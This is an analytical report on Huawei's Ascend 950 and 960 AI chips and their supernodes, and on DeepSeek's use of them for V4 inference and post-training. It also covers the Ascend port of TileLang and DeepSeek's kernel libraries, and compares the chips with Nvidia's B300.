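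A prompt of 10,000 tokens provides 20,000 operations per byte, far more than either version needs to run at top speed, so both process it at about the same speed despite the 950DT's faster memory. When a chip generates text for 64 users at once, it processes only 64 tokens at each step, or 128 operations per byte. The 950PR then reaches at most 20% of its top speed and the 950DT 51%, so the 950DT produces 2.5 times as many tokens. FP4 does not change these percentages, because it doubles both the arithmetic speed and the number of parameters in each byte.

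Mixture-of-experts models make decoding harder, since each of V3's 256 experts receives only one token in 32 on average. The system must process 4,000 tokens at once for each expert to get 125, and about 10,000 for each to get 313. An operator with fewer users must either leave arithmetic units idle or buy faster memory.

Training usually processes enough tokens at once to keep either version's matrix units busy. But after every batch, the system must also update the parameters and their running averages, which takes only a few operations per byte. Reading and rewriting 100 gigabytes of this data takes at least 50 milliseconds on the 950DT and 125 on the 950PR.

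An operator can use both versions for the same conversation, with 950PRs processing the prompt and 950DTs generating the answer. The 950PRs then have to send the 950DTs the data the model has stored about the prompt. For V3 and a 100,000-token prompt, that is 7 gigabytes, which a 1 TB/s link carries in 7 milliseconds.

Another reason for the split, according to Epoch AI, is that Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In early 2026 the Chinese memory maker CXMT produced very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, even though Huawei calls it HBM. A purported picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM, and the bandwidth is half that of the older 910C, which has the same memory capacity. CXMT may also have made a custom design for Huawei. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei is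 keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT, where it helps most.

Huawei's documentation also lists a 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory and the same 4 TB/s bandwidth. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei uses eight-layer memory stacks in this version, which are easier for CXMT to make than twelve-layer ones. A broken stack can't explain the lower capacity, since losing one of the chip's four stacks would leave 108 gigabytes and 3 TB/s. V3's 671 gigabytes of FP8 parameters fit on five 144-gigabyte chips with some room to spare but almost completely fill seven 96-gigabyte chips.

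### Inside the chip

The 950 package contains two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. The 910C's two dies were about 665 square millimetres each. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC.

The two main kinds of core on the dies are cube cores, which multiply matrices, and vector cores, which handle most of the other arithmetic, such as applying scaling factors or converting number formats. Xu said the 950 gives more of its computing resources to vector work than earlier Ascend chips do.

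The vector cores are also easier to program. Older Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient when all of them need the same operation. The 950 can also run many small threads, each working on its own piece of data. CUDA uses threads in this way, so programmers who know Nvidia's chips should find the 950 more familiar.

The 950 can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. If a program needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the older design fetches four times as much data as necessary. DeepSeek scales FP8 numbers in groups of 128, and each group happens to take up 128 bytes.

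Several of these features match what DeepSeek had requested. The 950 supports MXFP8, the microscaling version of FP8, whose scaling factors use the UE8M0 format that DeepSeek adopted for V3.1. The links are also much faster than the H800's. At 1 TB/s, the expert traffic in DeepSeek's example would take 6 microseconds per layer instead of 121. The 2.1-microsecond delay Xu gave for Huawei's new links would add about a third to that time. Xu did not say how much precision the chip keeps in its running totals, which was one of DeepSeek's main concerns.

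The match is weak evidence that DeepSeek helped design the 950. Huawei planned to sell the first version within six months of Xu's speech, so its engineers must have settled most of the design well before then. Xu said that customers had raised many problems and suggestions after DeepSeek released its models openly, but Huawei's response, as he described it, was mainly to open up its software and its Pangu models.

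### SemiAnalysis's tests of a 950PR

In October 2026 Shan and Patel published tests of a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory. They used pointer chasing to measure how long a core waits for data. The program fills part of the memory with a chain of entries, each containing the address of the next. The core must read one entry before it can fetch the next, so the total time divided by the number of steps gives the delay for a single read.

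For the first test, Shan and Patel ran more and more copies of such a program at once. The time per read stayed near 134 nanoseconds for up to 18 copies and rose to 182 at 56, probably because the copies competed for the same memory and connections. At 64 copies it jumped to 391, as one would expect from a chip with 56 working vector cores, because the last eight copies have to wait for the others to finish and the whole job takes about twice as long.

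They then ran a similar program on each core separately and compared how long each took to read the same addresses. A core usually reads memory near its own die faster, so cores on the same die should have similar patterns of fast and slow reads. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the two dies.

In another test, one vector core followed a chain while a second core either read memory or did arithmetic that needed no memory. The first core slowed down more when the two shared a connection, so the test showed how parts of the chip are grouped. By running cube and vector cores together, Shan and Patel also found that each cube core forms a unit with two vector cores. Twenty-eight such units contain 56 vector cores, which matches the count from the first test.

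These delays show how Huawei organised the chip but give little information about how fast it multiplies matrices. Huawei's monitoring tool showed the chip drawing 203 watts with no program running.

Shan and Patel also found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, memory stack heights and cache sizes. Some may be simulated or exist only for testing. They attribute the rest to sorting by quality, because only some dies and memory stacks reach the intended speed and power consumption. Chipmakers, including Nvidia, commonly sell dies with a few faulty cores as cheaper models. Huawei also sorts the memory, and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies.

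Pairing slower dies with slower memory wastes less than mixing them at random. If a 950PR's die reaches only 0.8 PFLOP/s, memory of 1.28 TB/s gives it the same 625 operations per byte as the full version, and faster memory would help little in prefill. But two chips sold as 950PRs may then perform quite differently, so the roadmap's figures are best read as those of a good chip. For training, where the chips work in step, a buyer would want thousands of the same grade.

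### Comparison with Nvidia's B300

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the raw speed of the 950 at FP4. This ratio compares dense speeds, which count every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds, which assume that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

The gap is smaller on other measures. The B300's FP8 figure below comes from Nvidia's specifications, and the other figures come from Epoch AI's analysis.

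| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 13.5 PFLOP/s | 2 PFLOP/s | 6.75 |
| FP8 speed | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 1 PFLOP/s | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Fast links, each way | 0.9 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 0.9 |

Nvidia gave the B300 extra FP4 circuits, which make it three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the 950 is only twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. For a company that trains in FP8, as DeepSeek did with V3, the more relevant comparison is FP8 speed, where the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950. For generating text with few users per chip, the ratio is closer to 2. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips would have the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

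The real gap may be wider than these figures show, because Nvidia's more mature software makes better use of its chips. Epoch AI also notes that the 950 has only about half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Results also depend heavily on the model. In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model generated 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT. According to Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, that matched rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a system with chips of the B300's generation. M4 moves some of the data it stores about earlier tokens to solid-state drives, which frees memory on the chip. A model that reads less data per token can make up for slower memory, so the result reflects M4's design as well as the 950DT's speed.

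Epoch AI expects the FP4 gap between Nvidia and Huawei to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Nvidia's next chip, Rubin (35 PFLOP/s), with the 950. If Huawei releases the 960DT early in 2027, as it now plans, the gap between the two companies' newest chips will be about nine times.

### How far supernodes make up the difference

Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei would need 486 Ascend 950s to match the FP4 speed of 72 B300s, 324 to match their FP8 speed, and 144 of the 950DT to match their memory bandwidth. A supernode of 1,024 chips has more chips than any of these matches requires.

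However, its links have to carry much more traffic over longer distances. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieved the same with 384 chips in its CloudMatrix 384, which uses the older 910C. According to Epoch AI, the larger design for the 950 has three levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a 1,024-chip group, and eight groups in an 8,192-chip supernode. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into this network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published figures showing how much data the network can carry from one half to the other.

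Software can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models are well suited to supernodes because their experts can be spread over many chips. Each chip then stores fewer experts, and each expert receives tokens from many users, which helps keep the arithmetic units busy. But the system also has to send more tokens between chips.

So far Huawei has built smaller supernodes than it announced. In 2025 Xu promised 8,192 chips for the 950 and 15,488 for the 960. 董 reports that the machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, exactly one group in the three-level design. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) also gives a maximum of 1,024 chips for the 950, and 4,096 for the 960. The 960 supernode's planned FP8 speed has therefore fallen from 30 to 8 EFLOP/s (30,000 to 8,000 PFLOP/s). Huawei may have lacked enough chips for the larger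 machines, or found the third level too difficult or unnecessary. It can still connect several supernodes through a slower network, and says such clusters could reach a million chips.

Most of Huawei's experience with supernodes is with the older Ascend 910C. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes using that chip, while those using the Ascend 950 had only recently entered large-scale commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

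Wang argued that supernodes also make training more efficient. In a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers, communication takes up more than 40% of the training time. Huawei simulated a cluster of the same size built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips each, and found that the share of the chips' top speed that went into useful work was 2.75 times as high. This gain is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast, and a gain of 2.75 times would require removing delays that take up 64% of the time.

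Another Huawei executive, Yang Chaobin, gave a smaller increase at the same event, from 20% of top speed to 35%. This 1.75-fold gain would require cutting the time by 43%, which fits Wang's statement better. 林 (2026), in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*, cautions that the 2.75 figure comes from Huawei's own simulation.

### The cost in power

A larger number of slower chips uses more electricity for the same work. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 performed 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system. The CloudMatrix 384 reaches about 300 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180 for the Nvidia system, so it is about 1.7 times as fast but needs more than four times the power. The efficiency gap may differ for the 950, since it is a new design and supports shorter number formats.

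Using more electricity is a smaller handicap in China than it might be elsewhere, because the country has plenty of it. Suppose a training run uses 10 gigawatt-hours on Nvidia's system and 26 on Huawei's. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $1.3 million, while ten thousand 950DTs would cost $200 million at Epoch AI's assumed price.

Copper cables carry fast signals only over short distances and can connect two cabinets at most, Xu said, so large supernodes need optical fibre. The CloudMatrix 384 uses 14 optical transceivers per chip, which convert electrical signals to light and back. They account for part of the system's power use and can fail, and Xu acknowledged that ordinary optical links were not reliable enough. Huawei's new links detect a fault and switch to another path within hundreds of nanoseconds, too quickly to affect the software.

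For the 960 supernode, Huawei moved the conversion of electrical signals into light to within a few centimetres of the chip, so the electrical signals travel less far and lose less energy. The supernode needs 5,500 of these optical units instead of 48,000 ordinary modules, which saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026). The two counts are consistent, because 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second carry about as much data as 48,000 modules at 0.8. Spread over 4,096 chips, the saving is about 134 watts per chip, or two thirds of what Shan and Patel's 950PR drew while idle.

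## April to September 2026: DeepSeek V4 on Ascend, a chip of its own, and large orders

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to its V3 models, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The finished V4-Pro followed on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. By September DeepSeek was reportedly planning one of the largest installations of Ascend chips in the world.

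### Ready on launch day

A few hours after the preview came out, Huawei said in a livestream that its 950PR and 950DT chips could already run V4, as Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. According to TrendForce, two older generations of Ascend servers, the A2 and A3, could also run both sizes of V4, and Huawei supplied sample code for fine-tuning it on its supernodes. The 950DT was not due on Huawei's cloud service until August, so Huawei probably prepared V4 on early samples. Cambricon also had working software for V4 that day. According to TrendForce, only Nvidia had software ready on release day in the past, and other chipmakers usually needed months.

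V4 was harder to run on American chips at first. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for running models, did not work well with V4, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of its code. AMD's software also worked badly for the first few days. DeepSeek may have contributed to these problems, since The Standard cited sources who said the company had withheld its latest model from American chipmakers. If that model was V4, Huawei's good start owed a lot to early access and is weak evidence of the quality of its chips.

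V4-Pro needs a lot of memory. Running a version with 4-bit parameters takes two A3 servers or four A2 servers, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. Either option provides 2,048 gigabytes, twice as much as V3.2 needed at 8 bits. The parameters alone fill about 800 gigabytes, so a single A3 server, which has 1,024 gigabytes, would have little room left for users' conversations.

DeepSeek also did not have enough chips to serve V4 to all its users. According to Chow and Chen, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei's 950PR supernodes would "ship at scale". So by April, DeepSeek's own service already depended on Huawei's deliveries.

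### Computing and communicating at the same time

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the models, describes a faster way to run mixture-of-experts layers, which DeepSeek says it tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. No earlier DeepSeek report had covered both kinds of chip in the same tests, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026).

If a layer alternates between arithmetic and transferring data to and from the experts, the links and the arithmetic units each sit idle part of the time. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. While one wave computes, the tokens for the next arrive and the results of the previous wave leave. A single large kernel manages the process.

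If the transfers take 4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 6, running them one after the other takes 10 milliseconds. Overlapping them perfectly takes only 6, which is 1.67 times as fast. In this simple model, the largest possible speedup is a factor of two, when both parts take equally long. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times in ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times in tasks that need quick answers, such as generating the attempts from which a model learns in post-training.

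DeepSeek gives one set of figures for both platforms. The figures compare the new method with older methods on the same hardware, so they don't show how fast an Ascend chip is compared with an Nvidia one. *DeepSeek V4*, a post on the blog zerofuturetech, still takes them as a sign that the two platforms perform equally well. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the kernel at first, and its libraries for Ascend followed at the end of September.

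### How fast the links need to be

DeepSeek also worked out how much link speed this method requires. Each expert has three matrices of h × d parameters, where h is the length of a token's list of numbers and d is the expert's inner width. At two operations per parameter, each token needs 6hd operations. The list takes up h bytes on the way to the expert and 2h bytes on the way back. The transfers can hide completely behind the arithmetic if

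chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte.

A chip that performs 1 PFLOP/s therefore needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second. Applying the formula to the FP8 speeds of three chips gives these results.

| Chip | FP8 speed | Link speed needed | Link speed available, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 2 PFLOP/s | 326 GB/s | 160 GB/s within a server, 40 GB/s between servers |
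| B300 | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOP/s | 163 GB/s | about 1,000 GB/s |

The 950DT has about six times the link speed that V4-Pro's expert traffic requires. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to provide only as much link speed as the traffic requires, because any extra takes up silicon and brings little benefit. If Huawei followed this advice, it would devote more of each chip to arithmetic. But the links also carry other kinds of traffic, especially in training.

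DeepSeek also wants chips to have more power headroom, because a kernel that uses the arithmetic units, memory and links all at once can exceed a chip's power limit and force it to slow down. It wants chips to notify each other faster, too. V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in FP4, but existing chips multiply an FP4 number by an FP8 number no faster than two FP8 numbers. Future chips could in theory do FP4-by-FP8 multiplication a third more efficiently.

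DeepSeek is also willing to change its models. It suggests replacing SwiGLU, a function that V4's experts apply between matrix multiplications, with a simpler one that needs no division or exponentials. V4 also drops V3's limit on how many servers the router can send a token to, which DeepSeek had introduced because the H800's links were slow. The proposals show that DeepSeek's engineers were thinking about how to divide up a chip's area and power, as a chip designer must. But DeepSeek addressed them to chipmakers in general, as it had in 2025, so they don't prove that it was working on a particular chip with Huawei.

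### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek did not say which chips it used to pre-train V4. zerofuturetech is almost certain they were Nvidia's, because no other maker's software was mature enough for a run of this size. This is an inference, but it is plausible because DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend and had reportedly obtained Blackwell chips.

The run was certainly large. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, so pre-training took about

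6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

That is about three times as many as V3 required. The 2,048 H800s that could train V3 in 54 days would have needed more than five months for V4, so DeepSeek probably had a bigger or faster cluster by then. EHangzhou called V4 a symbolic break from reliance on Nvidia, but the published evidence supports this only for inference.

### Post-training V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

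On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a research team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. According to Feng, the participants were Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. DeepSeek was not among them, and the team could do this without its help because V4's weights are open.

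In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) describes Huawei as the team's leader. But the detailed account published in July, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), comes from the AI training platform team at the Loop Area Institute, so Huawei's exact role is unclear.

Developers often adapt a large model by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Full-parameter post-training can adjust all the original parameters, which takes far more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro needs 25.6 terabytes. Li and colleagues give the 910C's memory as 64 gigabytes, so this would fill 400 of the chips, leaving no room for intermediate results.

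But a complete 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the team apparently counts each of the chip's two dies as a separate processor. If the Shenzhen government did the same, its "1,000 chips" were about 500 of the packages Huawei sells.

The team made room by moving 12 of the 16 bytes to the servers' ordinary memory. These bytes hold an exact copy of each parameter and two running averages, which the system needs only when it updates the parameters. The software fetches them in pieces. While the processor updates one piece, the next arrives and the previous one returns to server memory.

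### From 12% to 34% of top speed

With the publicly available training software, the processors did useful arithmetic at only 11.67% of their top speed. The team raised this to 34.22%, close to what developers usually achieve on large clusters. A company that bought Ascend chips and ran the public software would have had about a third of the team's performance.

Before these improvements, communication took up 52% of the working time the team recorded. The expert traffic that had troubled DeepSeek on the H800 accounted for only 14.5% of the communication time, because the supernode's links are so fast. Almost half of the communication time went to adding up partial results and combining corrections to the parameters. Another 37% went to passing data between processors that held different groups of layers, and much of that was waiting.

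Each processor's small memory was part of the problem. To fit the model, the team first split single layers across four processors, which then had to exchange partial results constantly. It later split the attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) across only two and stopped splitting individual experts.

The team also decided against DualPipeV, a schedule based on DeepSeek's own work. DualPipeV hides expert traffic, but each processor would have had to store about twice as many parameters. Expert traffic was too minor a problem on Ascend to justify using so much of its scarce memory.

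Some kernels were also inefficient. V4 saves arithmetic by reading only selected parts of the earlier text, but collecting these scattered parts is inefficient on the 910C. One kernel for the backward pass of this step took 17% of the computing time but kept the vector arithmetic units busy for only about a tenth of that. Ordinary matrix multiplications, by contrast, kept the matrix units busy for 85% to 95% of the time.

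The team built an AI agent called AuraKernel that rewrites a kernel, checks that it still gives correct results, measures its speed on a real chip and keeps the change if it helps. Neighbouring tokens select almost exactly the same parts of the text, but one kernel fetched these parts again for every token. The agent rewrote it to handle several tokens together, which made it up to 1.24 times as fast. A simpler kernel that rescales numbers became 11.9 times as fast.

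Engineers also merged long chains of tiny kernels. A single training step had launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which only copied numbers or converted them between formats. In one group of operations, keeping numbers in a 16-bit format while they moved through memory cut conversion time in the forward pass from 241 milliseconds to 8.

This suggests that Huawei's immature software was a real obstacle to training, and that skilled engineers could overcome much of it without a new chip. It also shows how much work a customer might have to do.

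The post-training also improved the model. The team trained it to turn written descriptions of planning problems, such as scheduling or transport, into mathematical models that a computer can solve. V4-Pro's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.0% to 86.7%, only five more correct answers out of 30. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test fell slightly. Serious calculation errors during training would probably have damaged these results.

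### Why this does not show that pre-training works

The team started from the finished V4-Pro parameters that DeepSeek had published, although the news site Coinlive wrote that the team had completed "the training" of the model. One stage of the team's work, confusingly called "continued pre-training", trains the finished model on more text about a particular subject. It is much smaller than the original pre-training.

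The team tested stability by running V4-Flash on 128 processors, and the run completed all 800 steps without invalid numbers. Each step covered 128 texts of at most 8,192 tokens, so the model processed no more than 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

Pre-training V4-Pro on the same kind of cluster would take very long. A 910C reaches about 0.78 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If 1,000 complete chips worked at 34.22% of that speed, they would need

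9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 0.78 × 10^15 × 0.3422) ≈ 3.6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 420 days. Ten thousand chips would need 42 days if they worked just as efficiently, but failures and delays become more frequent as a cluster grows. At one failure per chip every five years, a cluster of 1,000 loses a chip only about every 44 hours, so a short post-training run might finish before the first failure.

Pre-training also begins with random parameters and changes them much more than post-training does. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a section on how DeepSeek dealt with instability during pre-training. The 910C run could not test FP8 training either, because that chip has no circuits for FP8 arithmetic. The run is good evidence that Ascend chips can post-train a very large model, but in June it was still an open question whether they could train one from scratch.

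### A chip of DeepSeek's own

In July 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was developing its own AI chip for inference. An article in Capacity described the chip as a way for DeepSeek to rely less on both Nvidia and Huawei.

Inference is a sensible place for a new chip designer to start, because it tolerates faulty chips much better than training does. DeepSeek would also need kernels only for its own models, while Nvidia and Huawei have to support almost anything a customer might want to run.

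DeepSeek seems to have wanted its own chip to protect itself against dependence on Huawei. In April, it had to limit its service while it waited for Huawei's supernodes, which gave it good reason to look for another source. A chip of its own would also improve its bargaining position, even if it never produced many. The protection would be limited, though, if DeepSeek had to use the same Chinese chip factories and memory makers as Huawei, because the two companies would then compete for the same scarce supplies.

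DeepSeek's project to design its own chip could also explain why it would be useful to Huawei as a design partner. Engineers who have tried to design a chip know how much area, power and time each feature takes, so they can make more realistic requests than engineers who only write software. DeepSeek's advice on balancing arithmetic and links already shows some of this knowledge. If so, Huawei later drew on skills that DeepSeek had built up for its own chip.

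Both explanations may be correct, since a company can develop an alternative to its supplier while helping that supplier improve. The hedge explanation has more direct support because it matches the purpose Capacity reported. The idea that Huawei benefits from the project is an inference from the timing and DeepSeek's published work. The two explanations are also in some tension, because Huawei might hesitate to share its plans with a customer that could become a competitor.

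### 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia

In early September, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no plan at the time to train models on them. The schedule depended on how many chips Huawei could produce.

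At FP8, 160,000 of these chips have the same raw computing speed as about 36,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Their total memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating text, equals that of about 80,000 B300s. They would fill 156 of Huawei's 1,024-chip supernodes.

At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, the order would cost $3.2 billion, not counting buildings and power supply. DeepSeek could hardly have considered this when High-Flyer was its only source of funding, but in June it had raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. The chips would take up more than two fifths of that.

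TechNode adds that DeepSeek plans to expand the site to gigawatt-scale power use, and that the 160,000 chips would provide only part of its eventual capacity. This is plausible, because a gigawatt would supply more than 6 kilowatts per chip, probably several times what a 950DT needs even with cooling and networking. The plan is good evidence of how much DeepSeek expected to rely on Huawei, but it does not show that Huawei had delivered the chips or could do so soon.

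### What Liang told investors

On 21 September, The Information reported that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. According to two people, he told investors this when he described training on more domestic chips as a major priority. If the timing is right, he most likely meant the 950DT, since Huawei did not expect the 960DT to be ready until early 2027.

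Liang's remarks are better evidence of his intentions than of Huawei's ability to deliver. He had an interest in reassuring investors, who had just put billions into a company without secure access to Nvidia's chips, that it had another way to train its models. He kept control of DeepSeek after the funding round, so he could pursue this priority even if some investors doubted it would work.

The two reports differ on what DeepSeek wanted from Huawei. Bloomberg's sources described a very large purchase for inference, with no plan for training. Two weeks later, The Information's sources said Liang expected training chips within months.

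## September 2026: shared programming tools for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek said it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips and released them as open source. The release consisted of five libraries and an Ascend version of TileLang, the kernel language DeepSeek had already used for V3.2-Exp. Each component has a counterpart that DeepSeek had earlier published for Nvidia's chips, according to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026). Anyone can download the code and test it on an Ascend chip, whereas much of the press coverage of the partnership relies on unnamed sources.

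### How TileLang works

TileLang began at Peking University. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented it that April in *TileLang* and tested it on Nvidia and AMD chips. They wanted to fill a gap between CUDA and Triton. CUDA gives programmers full control but requires them to manage every detail. Triton, a simpler language from OpenAI, hides the threads and memory layout, so experts cannot tune them.

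A TileLang program looks much like ordinary Python. The programmer describes how blocks of a matrix, called tiles, move through the chip and what happens to them there. A compiler then turns this description into instructions for a particular chip. Wang and colleagues' main example multiplies two matrices, A and B, with 1,024 rows and columns each. In simplified form, the program does this:

```
for each 128 × 128 block of the result C, in parallel:
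    total = 0                  (kept in the fastest memory)
    for each of 32 slices:
        copy a 128 × 32 block of A into fast memory
        copy a 32 × 128 block of B into fast memory
        total = total + (block of A × block of B)
    copy total into C
```

The first line divides C into 64 blocks, which different parts of the chip can compute at the same time. Each block depends on 128 full rows of A and 128 full columns of B. At 2 bytes per number, these take up 524 kilobytes, too much for the fast memory of most chips, so the program loads them in 32 slices. It adds up the partial results, as the two chips in the earlier example did.

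Working in blocks greatly reduces memory traffic. If the chip fetched a whole row and a whole column from main memory for every entry of C, it would read 4.3 gigabytes. With these blocks, each number it fetches is used for 128 entries, and the total falls to 34 megabytes. Blocks of 256 by 256 would halve the traffic, but the running total for each block would take up four times as much of the fastest memory, so the best size depends on the chip.

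The program can also copy the next slice while it multiplies the current one. If a copy and a multiplication each take 1 microsecond, 32 slices take 64 microseconds without overlap and 33 with it. In TileLang, the programmer requests this with one setting, the number of slices to keep in progress.

The programmer also chooses the block sizes and the level of memory for each block. The compiler works out the rest, including how to divide a block among threads. In the example, 128 threads share a block of C, so each holds 128 of its 16,384 numbers. Matrix units accept numbers only in certain arrangements, so the compiler chooses the layout for the multiplication first, then chooses layouts for the other operations to match. If eight threads hold a four-by-four table, two threads to a row, and the next step adds a different number to each row, the compiler gives both threads in a row a copy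 of that row's number.

The choice of instruction matters just as much. On Nvidia's RTX 3090, Wang and colleagues compared three instructions that all multiply and add 8-bit numbers. The instructions reached about 18, 71 and 284 trillion operations per second. A program that used the slowest would still give correct results, but at about a sixteenth of the speed of the fastest.

### What changes on an Ascend chip

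CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes a low-level language called Ascend C, ready-made kernels and a library for communication between chips. The Ascend version of TileLang wraps Ascend C's instructions, so programmers don't have to write them by hand. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* explains that TileLang keeps the parts that depend on the chip separate from the parts that load and start a program. To support a new chip, developers add a translation stage without changing the rest.

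That stage has a lot to do, because the two kinds of chip organise the same multiplication differently.

| Step | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch blocks of A and B | into memory shared by a group of threads | into a buffer next to the cube core |
| Multiply | Tensor Cores | cube core, after a further copy into its small input buffers |
| Keep the running total | in the threads' registers | in the cube core's output buffer |
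| Scale or convert the result | general-purpose cores in the same processing unit | separate vector cores, two for each cube core |

On the H100, the same threads can start a multiplication and then scale its result. On the Ascend 950, the cube core must pass the result to a vector core, and each must signal the other when data is ready. A good kernel keeps both cores busy, which may require different block sizes and a different order of steps than on the H100. Blocks must also fit in several levels of buffers. In *Accelerating Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication with the Ascend AI Core*, a Huawei study of an earlier Ascend chip, Moustafa used several levels of blocks for very large matrices.

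DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend. This is narrower than 雷峰网's summary of TileLang as one set of code that runs on every chip, because DeepSeek's engineers may have had to rewrite some or all of the kernels for Ascend. The claim still matters because DeepSeek also said that TileLang accounts for most of the kernels used to train the V4 models. DeepSeek would need these kernels to move training to Ascend, but having them doesn't show that a long training run would succeed there.

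### The five libraries

DeepGEMM is DeepSeek's library for multiplying matrices. The Nvidia version reaches up to 1,550 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on an H800, more than three quarters of the chip's top FP8 speed. It works only on two generations of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek published a separate library, DeepGEMM-Ascend, for Ascend chips.

DeepEP handles traffic between experts. Its main operations are dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts, and combine, which collects and sums the results. DeepSeek once reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for this work, but the current Nvidia version is designed to use few or none. After an update in late November, the Ascend version reached 90% to 95% of the links' physical limit on groups of 8 to 32 chips, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*.

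FlashMLA computes attention, in which the model scores the stored earlier tokens against the current one, turns the scores into weights and forms a weighted sum. FlashMLA does all these steps in one kernel and keeps the scores in fast memory, whereas a simple program would write them to main memory and read them back.

DeepSeek's recent models read only selected parts of a long text. DeepSelect filters data quickly, and its main use is probably to find those parts. A good kernel can find the 2,000 highest of 100,000 scores without sorting them all. An earlier TileLang kernel for this step in V3.2 was 2 to 20 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version, according to 雷峰网. TileKernels covers routine work such as rescaling numbers and moving them around in memory. Kernels for this work do little arithmetic, but they had considerably slowed the post-training of V4-Pro on the 910C.

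DeepSeek said that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. The most detailed figures are for FlashMLA, which at its release reached 410 TFLOP/s in prefill and 360 in decode on an Ascend 950. By late November DeepSeek had raised these to 425 and 372, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the hardware's limit, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026).

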